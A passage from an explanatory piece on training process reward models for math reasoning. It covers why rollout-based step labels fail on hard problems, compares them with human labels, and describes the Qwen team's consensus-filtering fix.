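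The problem is worst when the questions are hard. If a model has a 10% chance of finishing correctly from a sound step, all eight completions will fail 43% of the time, and the method will label the step as wrong. If the model has the same chance of recovering from a flawed step, the method will label that step as correct 57% of the time. The test results fit this pattern. On school mathematics, rollout labels had an error-finding score of 74.0, compared with 68.2 for human labels. On olympiad-level problems, rollout labels scored 19.8 and human labels 44.3.

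Zhang and colleagues on the Qwen team point out that rollouts estimate the chance of eventually getting the right answer, whereas a process reward model should measure whether the current step is right. Reinforcement learning needs the first quantity, so the difference doesn't count against VinePPO in the same way. But if the reward depends only on the final answer, VinePPO credits wrong steps that usually lead to the right answer. The same team found that correct answers with faulty reasoning became more common as problems got harder.

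To fix this, they combined rollouts with a language model that judges each step, and kept a solution only when both methods located the error in the same place. This discarded about 60% of the data, yet the resulting model found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.
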